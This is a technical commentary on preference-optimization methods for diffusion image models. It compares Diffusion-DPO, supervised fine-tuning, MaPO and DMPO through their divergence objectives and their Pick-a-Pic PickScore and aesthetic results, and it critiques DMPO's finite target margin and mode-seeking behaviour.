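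$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p^*\,\|\,\hat p_\theta\big),\qquad \hat p^*\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r},\qquad \hat p_\theta\propto p_\theta^{\,\beta}\,p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\beta}$$

This divergence averages over the target's outputs, so it penalises a model heavily for missing any of them. A model that can't match the target exactly tends to spread out. The reverse divergence averages over the model's outputs and tends to concentrate the model on the target's main group of outputs.

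The proof replaces the pair with $K$ paths drawn from the reference model, each with a known reward. DPO's loss then becomes a cross-entropy between two softmax distributions over those paths, one computed from the rewards and the other from the path ratios. As $K$ grows, the loss approaches the forward divergence plus a constant. Real training uses two images per prompt with one binary label, draws no samples from the reference model, and estimates the path ratios from noised images. Fine-tuning also minimizes a forward divergence, but its target is the distribution of preferred images.

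The paper's own results don't show the two methods behaving alike. These are scores on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100:

| Training | SD1.5, PickScore | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | 22.03 | 5.99 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.24 | 22.24 | 5.92 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 22.56 | 5.99 |
| MaPO | – | 22.13 | 6.12 |
| DMPO | 21.65 | 22.64 | 5.94 |

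Fine-tuning did better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and worse on SDXL. The distance between the reference model and the data may explain this. Pick-a-Pic's images come from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, an improved version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them helps the weaker model more. For SDXL, the images are no better than those it already generates, and most of the useful information is in the comparison between preferred and rejected images.

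MaPO drops the reference model to cope with a mismatch between the preference images and what the model generates. This has less room to help on SDXL, because the preference images are already close to what SDXL generates. MaPO had the best aesthetic score on SDXL but barely improved PickScore. These results are therefore weak evidence of how it handles a large mismatch.

DMPO, the method Li and colleagues propose, minimises the reverse divergence. For a pair with estimated margin $u$, the loss is

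$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha}+\sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}$$

DMPO's loss has its minimum at $u=\log\big((1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)$, which is 4.6 for the published $\alpha=0.01$. Like LAIR's quadratic penalty, this loss gives the estimate a finite target, so DMPO's gains may come from stopping at a finite margin as well as from reversing the divergence. Comparing DMPO with DPO trained on slightly smoothed labels, which has the same target margin, would separate the two effects. Displacement can still occur with a finite margin, because both errors can rise by the same amount without changing the margin.

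In a two-dimensional test, the preferred data formed two groups in a ratio of 6 to 4. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger group. Li and colleagues consider DMPO's result more precise alignment, but a model that neglects the smaller group does not produce much of what people preferred.
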